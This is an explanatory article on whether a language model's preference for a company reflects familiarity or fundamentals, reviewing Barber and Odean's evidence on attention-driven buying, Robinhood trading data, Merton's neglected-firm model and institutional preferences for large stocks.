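# Does a language model's confidence in a firm reflect familiarity or fundamentals? A test drawn from Barber and Odean's work on investor attention

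## What do attention, familiarity, fundamentals and model confidence mean?

In investing, attention bias is the tendency to buy a company's shares because something has brought the company to mind, whether or not its earnings and price justify the purchase. Barber and Odean (2008) found in *All That Glitters* that individual investors are net buyers of stocks that catch their attention. Several recent studies find that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, favour large, heavily covered firms. A model's preference for a famous company over an obscure one could reflect evidence about the two companies or familiarity with the famous one's name.

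Toghrul Aghbabali, a doctoral student in finance, illustrates the worry with two hypothetical companies in CFA Institute's *Attention Bias in AI-Driven Investing* (2026), an opinion piece with no measurements of its own. The first is a small industrial company with improving profit margins but few analysts following it. A model that learned from little online discussion of the company may describe it cautiously. The second is a technology company in the headlines, which may get an optimistic write-up even as its shares become dangerously expensive. Anyone who took that optimism as an assessment of the company's accounts would be making a costly mistake.

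### How many investors use AI to choose stocks

The survey question closest to stock-picking comes from the broker eToro. Its *Retail investors flock to AI tools* (2025) reports that 19% of 11,000 retail investors (people investing their own money) in 13 countries used AI tools to pick or alter investments, up from 13% a year earlier.

Other surveys measure different things and report very different figures, so averaging them would be meaningless. YouGov found in June 2026 that 14% of American investors without an adviser, and 25% of those in Generation Z, use AI to learn about investment products or strategies, which is different from using it to choose a stock. *AI investing survey 2026* (2026), by SoFi, a company that sells investment accounts, found that 75% of investors use AI for decisions. Investors' attitudes to AI may matter more than these figures. *Young investors trust AI more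 than TV or celebrities*, a July 2026 survey by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, covered 666 people aged 18 to 40 who own or would consider investments, and 38% of them thought it fine to make an investment decision solely on what an AI tool produced.

Some people now let a model place their trades. In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood opened its platform to AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text. By late September, over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for such agents, according to Robinhood (2026). That is about half of one percent of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). The agents' accounts held a little over $250 million, compared with nearly $400 billion on the whole platform (金融界, 2026, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, a Chinese transcript of the October earnings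 call). Robinhood has since built agents into its own app, so customers no longer need technical skill to use one.

### Size and fundamentals

A company's market capitalisation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. A company with two billion shares at $50 each has a market capitalisation of $100 billion. This is the usual measure of a firm's size, but it is an odd one because it depends on what investors will pay, and so already reflects their opinion of the firm's future.

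Fundamentals are the financial facts that bear on a firm's value, such as earnings, cash flow, debt and growth. Whether they justify buying a firm's stock depends on the price. If one firm earns 100 times as much as another but has 200 times the market capitalisation, its buyers pay twice as much for each dollar of earnings. They need a reason to pay more, such as faster growth or less risk.

### Attention shocks and familiarity

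An attention shock is a short-lived event that makes investors notice a stock. Barber and Odean give news, abnormally high trading volume and extreme one-day returns as examples. Familiarity means how well known a firm is over the long run. A tiny drug developer whose shares double in a morning has had a large attention shock, but most investors will have forgotten its name by the end of the month. Nearly everyone knows a century-old soup maker, even on a day when there is no news to cause an attention shock.

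The distinction is sharper for a language model because of how it learns. In pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. The collection stops at some date, and news of a later price jump can reach the model only if somebody puts it in the prompt, gives the model a search tool or trains it further. Articles about earlier jumps are mixed in with everything else in the collection about the firm, so the model's familiarity with a firm comes from years of coverage, including coverage of past shocks. The obvious way to measure familiarity is training-data frequency, meaning how often the firm's name or ticker (its code on the stock exchange) appears in the text.

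Barber and Odean attribute attention-driven buying to the difficulty investors have in searching through the thousands of stocks they could buy. When a user names two firms and asks a model to choose between them, the model has nothing to search, which limits how far Barber and Odean's result carries over. A request for "five good stocks" is a closer parallel, since the model has to come up with the names itself.

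### What it means for a model to be confident

Language models write in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each step the model computes a score for every token that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If an experimenter rules out every reply except A and B, with scores *z*<sub>A</sub> and *z*<sub>B</sub>, the probability of A is

*e*<sup>*z*<sub>A</sub></sup> / (*e*<sup>*z*<sub>A</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*z*<sub>B</sub></sup>).

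Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one gives 73% and a gap of two gives 88%.

Preference confidence is the probability a model gives to naming one firm rather than another when someone asks which is the better investment. In *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models*, Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found that this confidence rises with a firm's size in Qwen models, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

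Answer confidence is how sure a model is that an answer or forecast is correct, for instance that a firm's revenue in 2023 was $4.1 billion. Researchers read it from the token probabilities or ask the model to state a percentage. They can then check whether the model is well calibrated, meaning that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Preference confidence is harder to grade, because "the better investment" has no correct answer until somebody specifies a measure and a period, such as total return over the next twelve months.

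A model can have one kind of confidence without the other. It may be almost certain that a firm's debts doubled last year, and prefer another firm for that reason. Neither kind is the same as knowledge. *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (2025) tested what models know about companies' financial details, and found that they gave more correct answers about firms with larger market capitalisations but were also more likely to make up answers about them. Both can happen if models decline fewer questions about large firms. The study hypothesises that higher confidence about large firms may be the cause.

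*Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) measures the direction of a model's preference separately from the model's uncertainty, using entropy for the uncertainty. Entropy is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible outputs and zero when it puts all of it on one.

A recommendation is different from the model's confidence. Suppose a model gives firm A 55% and firm B 45%. If the software always prints the most likely token, the user sees A every time, with no hint that the choice was close, so a small difference in probability can become completely one-sided advice. A portfolio weight, the share of the money that goes to each firm, also depends on how much the adviser wants to spread the risk. An adviser who felt sure that A was better might still put 40% into B. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) measures bias in the amounts invested, so its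 results relate to where the money would go and only loosely to how sure the model is.

One-sided advice doesn't have to start in pretraining. A report from the CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, distinguishes between implicit and explicit bias. Implicit bias arises from a model's pretraining data, architecture and training procedures, while explicit bias appears in observable choices, such as the data and sources the model uses. A chatbot that searches the web before answering could favour a famous firm simply because the search returned more pages about it.

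### Why size fits both explanations

Correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely two quantities move together. A positive correlation between a model's confidence and firms' size could reflect either familiarity or fundamentals, because size is a common cause of greater exposure and better evidence. Large firms get more analyst coverage and more news, and models have more text about them. They also tend to have larger cash flows, steadier share prices and longer financial records, and a careful analyst might count these in their favour.

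Two invented firms show the difficulty.

| | Alder Foods | Tarn Valves |
|---|---|---|
| Market capitalisation | $200 billion | $1 billion |
| News articles in ten years | 60,000 | 300 |
| Yearly cash flow | $10 billion | $60 million |
| Typical yearly swing in share price | 18% | 40% |
| Years of published accounts | 70 | 6 |

Suppose a model names Alder as the better investment with 85% probability. It may be responding to Alder's news coverage, or it may have judged the firms on cash flow, price stability and length of record. The 85% is equally consistent with both explanations. Adding a hundred more firms does not help if the larger firms are always the more famous ones.

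The correlation between confidence and firm size can't show whether confidence reflects exposure or fundamentals. Let *S* be a firm's size, scaled to have a variance of 1. Let its exposure be *S* + *u* and the strength of its fundamentals *S* + *v*, where *u* and *v* are chance departures, unrelated to size or to each other, each with variance *σ*². Whether confidence equals exposure or the strength of the fundamentals, its correlation with size is 1/√(1 + *σ*²), which is 0.89 when *σ*² is 0.25. Only *u* and *v* can distinguish the two explanations, so a test needs firms that are better known or financially stronger than their size suggests.

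The other findings of Dimino and colleagues also don't settle whether the models' confidence reflects familiarity or fundamentals. Risk factors tended to lower confidence, and the confidence rankings lined up better with fundamental data than with technical signals or growth indicators. This could reflect judgement about fundamentals, but the results would look roughly the same if the models were simply more confident in famous firms, provided those firms were the safer and more profitable ones in the sample.

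Showing that a model uses fundamentals would not show that it uses them well. In the table, Alder costs $20 for each dollar of yearly cash flow, and Tarn costs a little under $17. A model that preferred Alder only because $10 billion is more than $60 million would be responding to evidence but reasoning badly, because it would have ignored the price.

### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations make different predictions when exposure and evidence don't vary together. Brack Ingredients, a third invented firm, has the same market capitalisation as Alder Foods and nearly identical accounts. Alder's name is on tins in every supermarket, but Brack sells flavourings to other manufacturers, and hardly anyone outside the trade has heard of it. If confidence comes from familiarity, the model should favour Alder, and more strongly the wider the gap in exposure. If it comes from the evidence,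 the probability should be close to 50%.

Two firms can also have the same exposure but different fundamentals. Pell Pumps, for example, is as obscure as Tarn Valves and sells at a similar price relative to its earnings, but Pell's earnings are growing and it has little debt, while Tarn's earnings are flat and it has borrowed heavily. A model that judges by evidence should prefer Pell, and should reverse that preference if someone swaps the two firms' accounts. A model that goes by familiarity should be close to indifferent before and after the swap.

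*Are LLMs Rational Investors?* (2024) contains an early experiment with equal evidence. The researchers changed only the company in each news item and checked whether the models' scores followed market capitalisation. The correlation was below 10% for every model. This is some evidence against the familiarity explanation, but market capitalisation is only a stand-in for exposure, and scoring a news item is a different task from choosing between two firms.

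A real model could respond to both familiarity and fundamentals, so a test should measure how much each contributes. It is also hard to give a model equal evidence about two firms. A prompt may supply the same figures for Alder and Brack, but the model may have learned decades of Alder's history in pretraining and almost nothing about Brack. A well-calibrated model would then be less sure of facts about Brack. Preferring Alder's shares for that reason is much harder to defend, because a model's ignorance of a firm is not in itself a sign that the firm will do badly.

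## What did Barber and Odean find about attention and buying?

The search problem that Barber and Odean describe affects buyers much more than sellers, who usually have only a handful of stocks to choose from. At the large discount brokerage that supplied much of their data, the median household held fewer than three stocks. Its customers could also have sold stocks they didn't own by selling short (borrowing a share, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less), but only 0.29% of their positions were short.

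A seller can therefore think about each holding in turn. A buyer without a computer can't do that for the whole market, so Barber and Odean propose that most buyers consider only stocks that have recently caught their attention, then choose among those according to their preferences. Suppose one company's shares fell 20% yesterday and another's rose 20%. A contrarian may buy the first and a trend follower the second, but neither buys any of the thousands of stocks that barely moved.

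Many formal models of financial markets do not allow for such an effect, because they treat a decision to sell as the reverse of a decision to buy. In 1987 the economist Robert Merton suggested that investors save effort by actively following only a few stocks. If so, they would not buy an unfamiliar stock on impulse, and their purchases would not lean towards stocks in the news.

Barber and Odean put their own argument into a small mathematical model. Let *y* be news about a firm's earnings, with an average of zero and a variance of *φ*². Investors with no special information make *m*(*A* + *y*²) purchases on average, where *m* is the intensity of their trading and *mA* is the buying that has nothing to do with attention. Their average sales are *m*(*A* + *κy*² + (1 − *κ*)*φ*²), where *κ* is how strongly attention affects selling compared with buying. Subtracting sales from purchases gives

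*m*(1 − *κ*)(*y*² − *φ*²).

If attention affects selling less than buying, *κ* is below 1. These investors are then net buyers when the news is more than one standard deviation from its average, in either direction, and net sellers when it is closer to average. Because of the squared term, the model assumes that bad news attracts as many buyers as good news of the same size. The trading records could have contradicted this assumption.

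### How they measured attention and buying

The large discount brokerage supplied the records of 78,000 households from 1991 to 1996. A smaller discount brokerage, whose customers were probably more active and sophisticated, supplied 14,667 accounts from 1996 to mid-1999. A large full-service brokerage supplied the trades of 665,533 investors from 1997 to mid-1999. For comparison, Barber and Odean used the trades of 43 institutional money managers between 1993 and early 1996, from the Plexus Group, a consulting firm. They consider the individual investors fairly representative of Americans who trade shares, but they treat the institutions only as an illustration.

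Barber and Odean could not ask hundreds of thousands of investors which stocks they had thought about each day, so they used three indirect measures of attention.

- **Abnormal volume** is the value of a day's trading in a stock divided by the stock's own daily average over the previous 252 trading days, about a year.
- **The previous day's return** is the percentage change in the stock's price. Barber and Odean used the previous day because heavy buying could itself push up today's price, and because many people hear of a jump only after the market has closed.
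- **News** records whether the Dow Jones News Service mentioned the firm that day. On an average day it carried nothing about 91% of firms.

Each day they ranked all stocks by volume and by return, and divided each ranking into ten equal groups, or deciles. They then halved the extreme deciles to isolate the most eye-catching 5%. For every group of stocks they calculated the buy-sell imbalance:

(purchases − sales) / (purchases + sales).

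If a brokerage's customers make 180 purchases and 98 sales of the stocks in one group, the imbalance is 82/278, or 29.5%. If they make 45 purchases and 65 sales, it is −20/110, or about −18%. Barber and Odean calculated the imbalance for each day and averaged the results. They did this by both the number and the value of trades, but they prefer the number for studying how people decide, because value gives wealthy customers more weight.

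The evidence for attention-driven buying is the difference in buy-sell imbalance between stocks that attract attention and stocks that don't. A positive imbalance alone is not enough, because customers of the large discount brokerage made 1,082,107 purchases and 887,594 sales over the whole period, an imbalance of almost 10% across all stocks.

### What individual investors bought

At the large discount brokerage, the buy-sell imbalance was −18.15% for the decile of stocks with the lowest abnormal volume and +29.5% for the top 5%, and it rose at every step in between. Customers made about 69 purchases for every 100 sales in the lowest group and about 184 for every 100 sales in the highest group. Heavy trading cannot produce this result mechanically, because every purchase is somebody else's sale, so other investors had to be net sellers when these customers were net buyers.

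Sorting stocks by the previous day's return produced a U-shaped pattern in the imbalance. It was 29.4% after the worst returns, fell to 1.8% in the eighth decile, where stocks had made modest gains, and climbed back to 24% after the best. The theory predicts a U if a dramatic move in either direction makes people consider buying a stock. The imbalance would have risen with returns if customers had simply liked winners, and fallen if they had been hunting for bargains.

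The U-shaped pattern was less clear at the full-service and small discount brokerages. Customers of the full-service brokerage bought the previous day's big losers heavily but were much less keen on the big winners, and by value they sold more of the winners than they bought. At the small discount brokerage, the buy-sell imbalance after the best returns was only 3.8%. There is therefore stronger evidence that individuals buy after a sharp fall than after a sharp rise.

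News had a smaller effect. The large discount brokerage's imbalance was 9.35% for stocks in the news and 2.70% for the rest. News was the crudest of the three measures because it counted a routine press release the same as the indictment of a famous chief executive. Stocks in the news had an imbalance of 17.39% on days when their price fell and 1.74% on days when it rose. Barber and Odean suggest that investors are reluctant to sell at a loss, which would reduce sales on days when the price falls. Another possible reason is that some customers leave standing orders to buy at a lower price, which are filled when the price drops to that level.

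The table gives the imbalances by number of trades, in percent, for all six groups of investors.

| | Lowest volume decile | Top 5% by volume | Worst 5% of returns | Eighth return decile | Best 5% of returns | In the news | Not in the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large discount brokerage | −18.2 | 29.5 | 29.4 | 1.8 | 24.0 | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| Full-service brokerage | −25.3 | 19.3 | 25.8 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 16.2 | −1.8 |
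| Small discount brokerage | −20.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | −1.5 | 3.8 | 6.8 | −0.7 |
| Momentum managers | 14.7 | 6.7 | −21.0 | 19.3 | 21.5 | 13.4 | 12.2 |
| Value managers | 34.6 | 4.8 | 17.3 | 7.9 | −17.3 | 6.4 | 11.0 |
| Diversified managers | 12.5 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 7.3 |

### Professional managers did not share the pattern

These results do not apply to investors in general. Professional managers' imbalances were generally higher on low-volume days than on high-volume days, the reverse of the pattern for individuals. The difference was greatest for value managers, who look for stocks that seem cheap. Their imbalance was 34.6% for the quietest stocks and 4.8% for the busiest. All three groups of managers still made more purchases than sales of the busiest stocks, but their imbalances were smaller for these stocks than for others.

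No group of managers bought heavily after both very high and very low returns. Momentum managers, whose strategy is to buy stocks that have been rising, sold the previous day's losers and bought its winners. Value managers did the opposite. In both cases, a large price move probably changed whether the stock met the manager's criteria, rather than bringing a forgotten stock to mind.

The theory gives reasons to expect this. Professionals spend more time searching for stocks to buy and use computers to narrow the search, for instance to firms in one industry with low price-to-earnings ratios. They also own many more stocks than individuals do, and some sell short, so choosing what to sell is a search problem for them too.

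Later work found that attention can also influence what professionals sell. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) examined 783 institutional portfolios worth $573 million on average. The managers sold their best and worst performers at rates more than 50% higher than holdings with middling returns, while past returns had little to do with what they bought. They bought with skill, but their sales did about 0.8 percentage points a year worse than selling another holding at random would have done. Hartzmark (2015) found in *The Worst, the Best, Ignoring All the Rest* that individuals also tend to sell the most extreme winners and losers in their portfolios. These findings are consistent with Barber and Odean's claim, which is only that attention influences individuals' buying more than their selling.

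### The effect was about as strong for large firms

Barber and Odean found attention-driven buying among both small and large firms, which is different from showing that investors prefer large firms. To check whether small stocks were driving their results, they divided the market into small, medium and large firms and repeated the calculations for the large discount brokerage. Among large firms, the buy-sell imbalance rose from −31.89% in the lowest volume decile to 28.26% in the top 5% by volume, a bigger rise than among small firms. The gap between stocks with and without news was slightly smaller among large firms, at 9 percentage points compared with 12 among small firms. The effect was clearly weaker for large firms only after sharp gains, when customers bought small firms much more readily.

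If anything, these customers favoured small firms. Among stocks in the news, the imbalance was 19.87% for small firms and 6.52% for large ones. Small firms also had the higher imbalance among stocks with no news.

Size matters so little here because Barber and Odean compared each stock's trading volume with its own past volume. A giant company whose shares trade heavily every day has an abnormal volume of about 1, the same as a tiny company on an ordinary day. The measure therefore picks up attention shocks and largely filters out familiarity. These results can't show whether investors also have a standing preference for large or well-known firms.

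### Could limits on selling explain the result?

Barber and Odean consider a rival explanation in which attention affects buying and selling equally, but a dramatic event makes investors disagree about a firm. Anyone who becomes optimistic can buy the stock, but those who become pessimistic can sell only if they already own it or are willing to sell short, which hardly any individuals are. Pessimistic individuals who don't own the stock therefore mostly do nothing, while pessimistic institutions sell. Individuals would then be net buyers even if nobody bought a stock just because they noticed it.

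To separate the two explanations, Barber and Odean looked only at trades in stocks that the customer already owned and could therefore sell as easily as buy. If limits on selling fully explained the imbalance, an event should affect purchases and sales of these stocks about equally. If attention matters, the buy-sell imbalance should still rise on busy days, because a stock the customer owns competes with thousands of others when they choose what to buy, but with only a few when they choose what to sell.

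Nearly all the imbalances in this test were negative, which is expected when people can sell only stocks they own but often buy ones they don't. But at the large discount brokerage, the imbalance rose from −54.22% for the lowest volume decile to −24.97% for the top 5%. It was also higher for stocks in the news and after large falls. Large gains did not have the same effect at the other two brokerages, where the imbalance was lower after the best returns than after average ones. That fits earlier evidence that people like to sell shares for more than they paid.

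Barber and Odean also compared stocks with and without exchange-traded options, contracts that give pessimists another way to bet against a firm. They found very similar patterns in both groups and concluded that limits on selling may contribute to the result but don't fully explain it. That seems a fair reading of both tests.

An earlier study of trading around earnings announcements suggested that investors might instead buy because brokers, who recommend buying more often than selling, call them when a firm reports its earnings. This explanation is less plausible for customers of a discount brokerage, who mostly make their own decisions. The imbalances also followed similar patterns on days with no earnings or dividend announcement nearby.

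Sorting stocks by volume, return or news cannot fully isolate the effect of attention, because the event that catches people's attention may also give them a reason to buy. A 20% fall, for example, makes a stock both more noticeable and cheaper. Individuals bought after both rises and falls, which counts against any single reason of this kind, but different investors may have had different reasons. Later studies got closer to isolating attention.

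### Search volume as a direct measure of attention

*In Search of Attention* (Da, Engelberg and Gao, 2009) measures attention more directly, using Google searches for firms' tickers. A newspaper can mention a firm without anyone reading the article, but someone who searches for its ticker must be thinking about it. The paper compares each week's search volume for the tickers of 3,606 American stocks, from 2004 to 2008, with the median of the previous eight weeks. Like abnormal volume, this captures bursts of attention that are unusual for the firm.

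The people searching for stocks seem to be individual investors. When searches for a stock rose by 1%, orders from individual investors rose by about 0.09% that month. The rise was 0.26% at Madoff Securities, a trading venue that paid brokers to send it orders and so tended to receive orders from less informed investors.

If individuals become net buyers when a stock catches their attention, their buying should push the price up, and the price should later fall back because nothing about the firm has changed. A typical burst of searching (one standard deviation) was followed by an extra return of 0.19% in the first week and 0.15% in the second, compared with similar stocks. Between the fifth week and the end of the year, the stocks lost 0.29%, nearly all of that gain. The reversal falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in the full sample, but Da and colleagues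 report that it is significant for the smaller half of the firms. The initial rise also appeared only in that half.

They found a similar pattern in initial public offerings, when a company first sells shares to the public. Offerings with a large jump in searches the week before rose 17.0% on their first day, compared with 10.9% for the others. Among the offerings with big first-day gains, those with heavy searching did badly over the following year, while the rest kept their gains. Good news about the firms would not easily explain that difference.

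Ticker searches are a noisy measure of investor attention. Someone who searches for "CAT" may want Caterpillar's share price, but is more likely to be looking for something about cats. deHaan, Lawrence and Litjens (2024), in *Measuring Investor Attention Using Google Search*, tracked where people went after searching for the tickers of S&P 500 firms and found that 69% of searches had nothing to do with investing. Da and colleagues had checked that dropping obviously ambiguous tickers hardly changed their results, but even for four-letter tickers that are not common words or brands, 47% of searches were unrelated to investing. Such noise can hide a real effect or create a false one, so the exact effect sizes in the search study are less reliable than the general pattern of a rise and a reversal.

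The effect of attention on prices also depends on whose attention it is. Ben-Rephael, Da and Israelsen (2015), in *It Depends on Where You Search*, measured institutional attention through searches and reading on Bloomberg terminals, which cost over $20,000 a year and so are rare among individuals. When an earnings announcement drew institutions' attention, the price moved further that day and drifted very little afterwards. Their attention helped the price reflect the news, whereas individuals' attention tended to push the price up temporarily, whatever the news was.

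### Robinhood users and the returns that followed

Robinhood offered a stronger test. Until August 2020, it published how many of its users held each stock. *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang, Odean and colleagues, 2022) uses these counts from May 2018 onwards. About half of Robinhood's users were first-time investors, who are unlikely to have settled rules for choosing stocks and so should depend more on which stocks get their attention.

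Robinhood users' buying was unusually concentrated, with ten stocks accounting for 35% of their net buying on an average day, compared with 24% for individual investors generally. Selling was less concentrated in both groups, as the search argument predicts. Ten stocks accounted for 25% of net selling by Robinhood users and 14% by individual investors generally.

Robinhood's outages provided a natural experiment. On 2 March 2020 the app was down for almost the whole trading day, while customers of other brokers could trade as usual. For the average stock, individual investors' share of all trading fell to about 6% below its normal level. For the 50 stocks likely to attract a crowd, based on earlier returns, volume, searches and news, it fell 28%. Robinhood users had evidently been trading those stocks much more than other individual investors had.

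Robinhood's "Top Mover" list came closest to separating attention from reasons to buy. It showed the 20 stocks with the largest price changes of the day, mixing rises and falls, whereas most financial websites list them separately. Robinhood users bought the extreme losers about as eagerly as the extreme winners, while other individuals much preferred the winners. The list also excluded firms with a market capitalisation below $300 million. Barber and colleagues compared firms just above and just below that threshold whose prices had moved by similar amounts. The number of users buying jumped at $300 million but not at $250 million, where the list's rules didn't change. A firm worth $310 million is hardly a better investment than one worth $290 million, so the jump is hard to attribute to anything except being on the list.

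The researchers then looked at what happened to prices after users rushed into a stock. Each day, among stocks that already had at least 100 users and gained more, they picked the 0.5% with the largest percentage increases. This gave 4,884 episodes. The shares rose 14% on average on the day of the rush, although about a third fell sharply. They lost 3.5% relative to the market over the next five days and 4.7% over 20 days. Losses were larger after more extreme rushes, averaging 19.6% in the 45 cases where the number of holders grew by at least 750% in a day.

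Prices that have just jumped often fall back, whoever was buying. Barber and colleagues controlled for this and still found a loss of nearly 3% over five days. They also found losses after Robinhood users rushed into stocks whose price had dropped overnight, where there was no jump to reverse. Other traders seem to have expected the falls, because short selling rose sharply in the stocks these users were crowding into.

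Overall, Robinhood users' combined performance was not reliably different from standard benchmarks. The losses were concentrated in the episodes of crowding and confined to smaller firms. Stocks of firms worth less than $1 billion lost around 4% in the five days after a rush, while those of larger firms showed no clear pattern. In the 2008 study, individuals bought large stocks that caught their attention as readily as small ones, but moving a large firm's stock price takes far more money.

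## Do investors also favour large and familiar stocks?

Barber and Odean's trading records show what people bought after a stock caught their attention. Other researchers have looked at what investors own to find out whether they have a standing preference for certain firms. Individuals tend to own shares in firms they know from daily life. Institutions such as mutual funds and pension funds own more shares in large firms, often for practical reasons.

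### Holding only the stocks one knows

*A Simple Model of Capital Market Equilibrium with Incomplete Information* (Merton, 1987) explains why investors might follow only a few stocks. Merton suggests that investors must first learn what a firm does and how to value it before they can use its earnings announcements, and few people will do that for thousands of firms. In his model, each investor chooses sensibly among the stocks they know about and holds no others. Investors leave out unknown firms because they never consider them, not because they dislike them.

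This makes the unknown firm's shares cheaper. Somebody has to own them all, so if few investors know the firm, each must hold a lot of it. Those investors bear a risk they could otherwise have spread, and they will do so only if the price is low enough to promise a higher return. The extra return is roughly

*δσ*²*x*(1 − *q*)/*q*,

where *δ* is investors' aversion to risk, *σ*² is the variance in the firm's return that has nothing to do with the wider market, *x* is the firm's share of the stock market's total value and *q* is the fraction of investors who know about it. If everybody knows the firm, *q* is 1 and the extra return is zero.

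Merton's example is a firm worth $200 million in a $2 trillion market, so *x* is 0.0001. It has 22,500 shareholders out of 45 million investors, so *q* is 0.0005. With *δ* at 2 and *σ*² at 0.08, the extra return is slightly over 3% a year. The return is this high because the shareholders would have a fifth of their stock market wealth in one small firm. If one investor in ten knew about the firm, the extra return would be only about 0.01%, so in this model neglect matters mainly for firms that hardly any investors know about.

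Size and recognition have opposite effects on returns in Merton's model. Of two equally well-known firms, the larger should have the higher return, because the same number of investors must hold a greater value of stock. In practice, larger firms are also better known, which pushes their returns down. Among 1,387 American firms at the end of 1985, the largest tenth were worth almost 600 times as much as the smallest tenth, but only 12 times as much per shareholder. Sorting firms by size alone therefore mixes the effect of size with the effect of recognition.

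### Customers who own their phone company

*Familiarity Breeds Investment* (Huberman, 2001) examines a case where familiarity varied but size mattered much less. The break-up of AT&T in 1984 left seven regional companies providing most local telephone service in the United States. All seven were large, and anyone in the country could buy their shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Huberman compared their shareholders in 47 states and Washington, D.C., at the end of 1996. Everywhere except Montana, the local company had more shareholder accounts than any of the other six, and on average it had 63% more than the next most popular. The average account held $13,817 in the local company and $8,869 in the others. These two averages exclude BellSouth, which reported only individual holders.

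Under standard investment theory, customers should instead buy shares in a distant company to spread their risk, because a regional slump could hurt a customer's job and the local phone company at the same time.

Huberman doubts that local customers knew something useful about the company, because better information should give investors reasons to sell as often as reasons to buy, and these investors seemed mostly to buy and hold. But familiarity can come with real knowledge. Huberman cites Coval and Moskowitz, who found that American fund managers favoured nearby firms and earned unusually good returns on them. Fund managers can visit nearby firms and talk to their executives, whereas phone customers are unlikely to learn much about the company from their bills.

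Familiarity may also change what people expect. In an experiment by Kilka and Weber that Huberman describes, American and German business students forecast the returns of stocks from both countries. When students felt more competent to judge a stock, they expected a higher return and thought a narrower range of returns was possible. This is close to having higher preference confidence and higher answer confidence at once.

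Loyalty may also affect which stocks investors choose. Keloharju, Knüpfer and Linnainmaa found that customers of a stockbroker tended to avoid shares in its direct competitors. Those customers had probably heard of the competitors, so familiarity alone would not explain why they avoided the shares.

Firms can also become familiar through advertising. Grullon, Kanatas and Weston (2004), in *Advertising, Breadth of Ownership, and Liquidity*, found that firms with larger advertising budgets had more individual and institutional shareholders, other things being equal. Their shares were also more liquid (easier to trade without moving the price). But firms choose their own budgets, so something else about a firm could lead it to advertise more and also attract shareholders. Hillert and Ungeheuer (2015), in *Ninety Years of Media Coverage and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, also cite a later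 study that used more frequent advertising data and found evidence against a strong effect on liquidity.

### Why institutions own more of the large firms

Institutions with no preference about size would own the same fraction of every firm, so they would have 200 times as much money in a $200 billion firm as in a $1 billion firm. Similarly, a model that puts more money into large firms may only be investing in proportion to each firm's market value.

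Gompers and Metrick (1999), in *Institutional Investors and Equity Prices*, looked at the fraction of each firm's shares that institutions owned. They covered every American institution managing more than $100 million in each quarter from 1980 to 1996, and compared ten characteristics of the firms at once. Institutions consistently owned a greater fraction of the shares in firms that were larger, traded more heavily and had higher share prices.

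Falkenstein (1996), in *Preferences for Stock Characteristics as Revealed by Mutual Fund Portfolio Holdings*, found that mutual funds preferred visible stocks that were cheap to trade. According to the CFA Institute's 1997 digest of the study, most funds avoided small firms unless they specialised in them. Funds also tended to avoid firms that major newspapers rarely wrote about. News coverage therefore seems to matter to professionals too, though they may avoid little-reported firms simply because these take more work to find and their risk is harder to estimate.

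Trading costs are probably the best explanation for the preference for large stocks. Suppose a $10 billion fund wants to put 1% of its money into one stock. That is $100 million, or 0.05% of a $200 billion firm but 20% of a $500 million one. Buying a fifth of a firm would drive the share price up, and selling the shares later would drive it down. Many diversified funds also aren't allowed to own more than 10% of a firm's voting shares.

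Legal prudence is a weaker explanation. People who manage other people's money may have to defend their choices in court, and an old, well-established company is easier to defend. Institutions owned more of older firms and of those in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. But they also owned more of volatile stocks and less of those with high dividends, the opposite of what prudence would suggest. Only banks, which face the strictest legal standard, favoured stocks with high dividends.

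Index benchmarks also encourage managers to hold large firms, because clients often compare a manager's results with an index that weights firms by market capitalisation. A manager who leaves out a giant firm will fall behind the index if that firm does well, while leaving out a tiny one makes almost no difference. Most mutual funds' investment styles cluster around a broad market benchmark, according to *On Mutual Fund Investment Styles*.

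The preference for large stocks can also change over time. Knowledge at Wharton's *Growth in Institutional Investing* describes research by Blume and Keim, who found that institutions, especially hedge funds, reduced their holdings of larger stocks and increased those of smaller ones between 1980 and 2010.

These practical reasons don't apply to a model that only picks the better investment from two firms, because it has no $100 million position to sell and no client comparing its returns with an index. It could still have learned the preference from text written by people who do have such reasons.

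### Does the preference cost money?

From 1926 to 1979, small American stocks returned 12.2% a year and large ones 8.2%. From 1980 to 1996, small stocks returned 13.3% and large ones 15.9%. Gompers and Metrick link this reversal to the growth of institutions, whose share of the market rose from 26.8% to 51.6%. Institutions preferred large stocks, so demand for those stocks rose as institutions grew. Gompers and Metrick calculate that this could have raised the price of large stocks relative to small ones by nearly 50%, or about 2.3% a year. The estimate depends on an assumption about how strongly prices respond to demand. If it is roughly right, owners of large stocks gained partly because money was moving to institutions, and that gain would end once the money stopped moving.

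These figures are about size. For familiarity, the best-known evidence that neglected stocks earn more comes from *Media Coverage and the Cross-section of Stock Returns* (Fang and Peress, 2009). Fang and Peress counted articles in four national newspapers about every company on the New York Stock Exchange and 500 from NASDAQ, from 1993 to 2002. Stocks with no articles in a month returned 1.35% on average the next month, compared with 0.96% for heavily covered stocks. After adjustments for size, risk and other known influences on returns, the gap was about 3% a year. It came mainly from high returns on the neglected stocks, as Merton's theory suggests. If attention had pushed the prices of famous stocks too high, the gap would be expected to come from poor returns on those stocks instead.

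The gap was 8% to 12% a year in some groups, such as small firms and firms with few analysts, but there was no reliable gap among large firms. With every adjustment included, however, the overall result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the estimate for the smallest third of firms falls well short.

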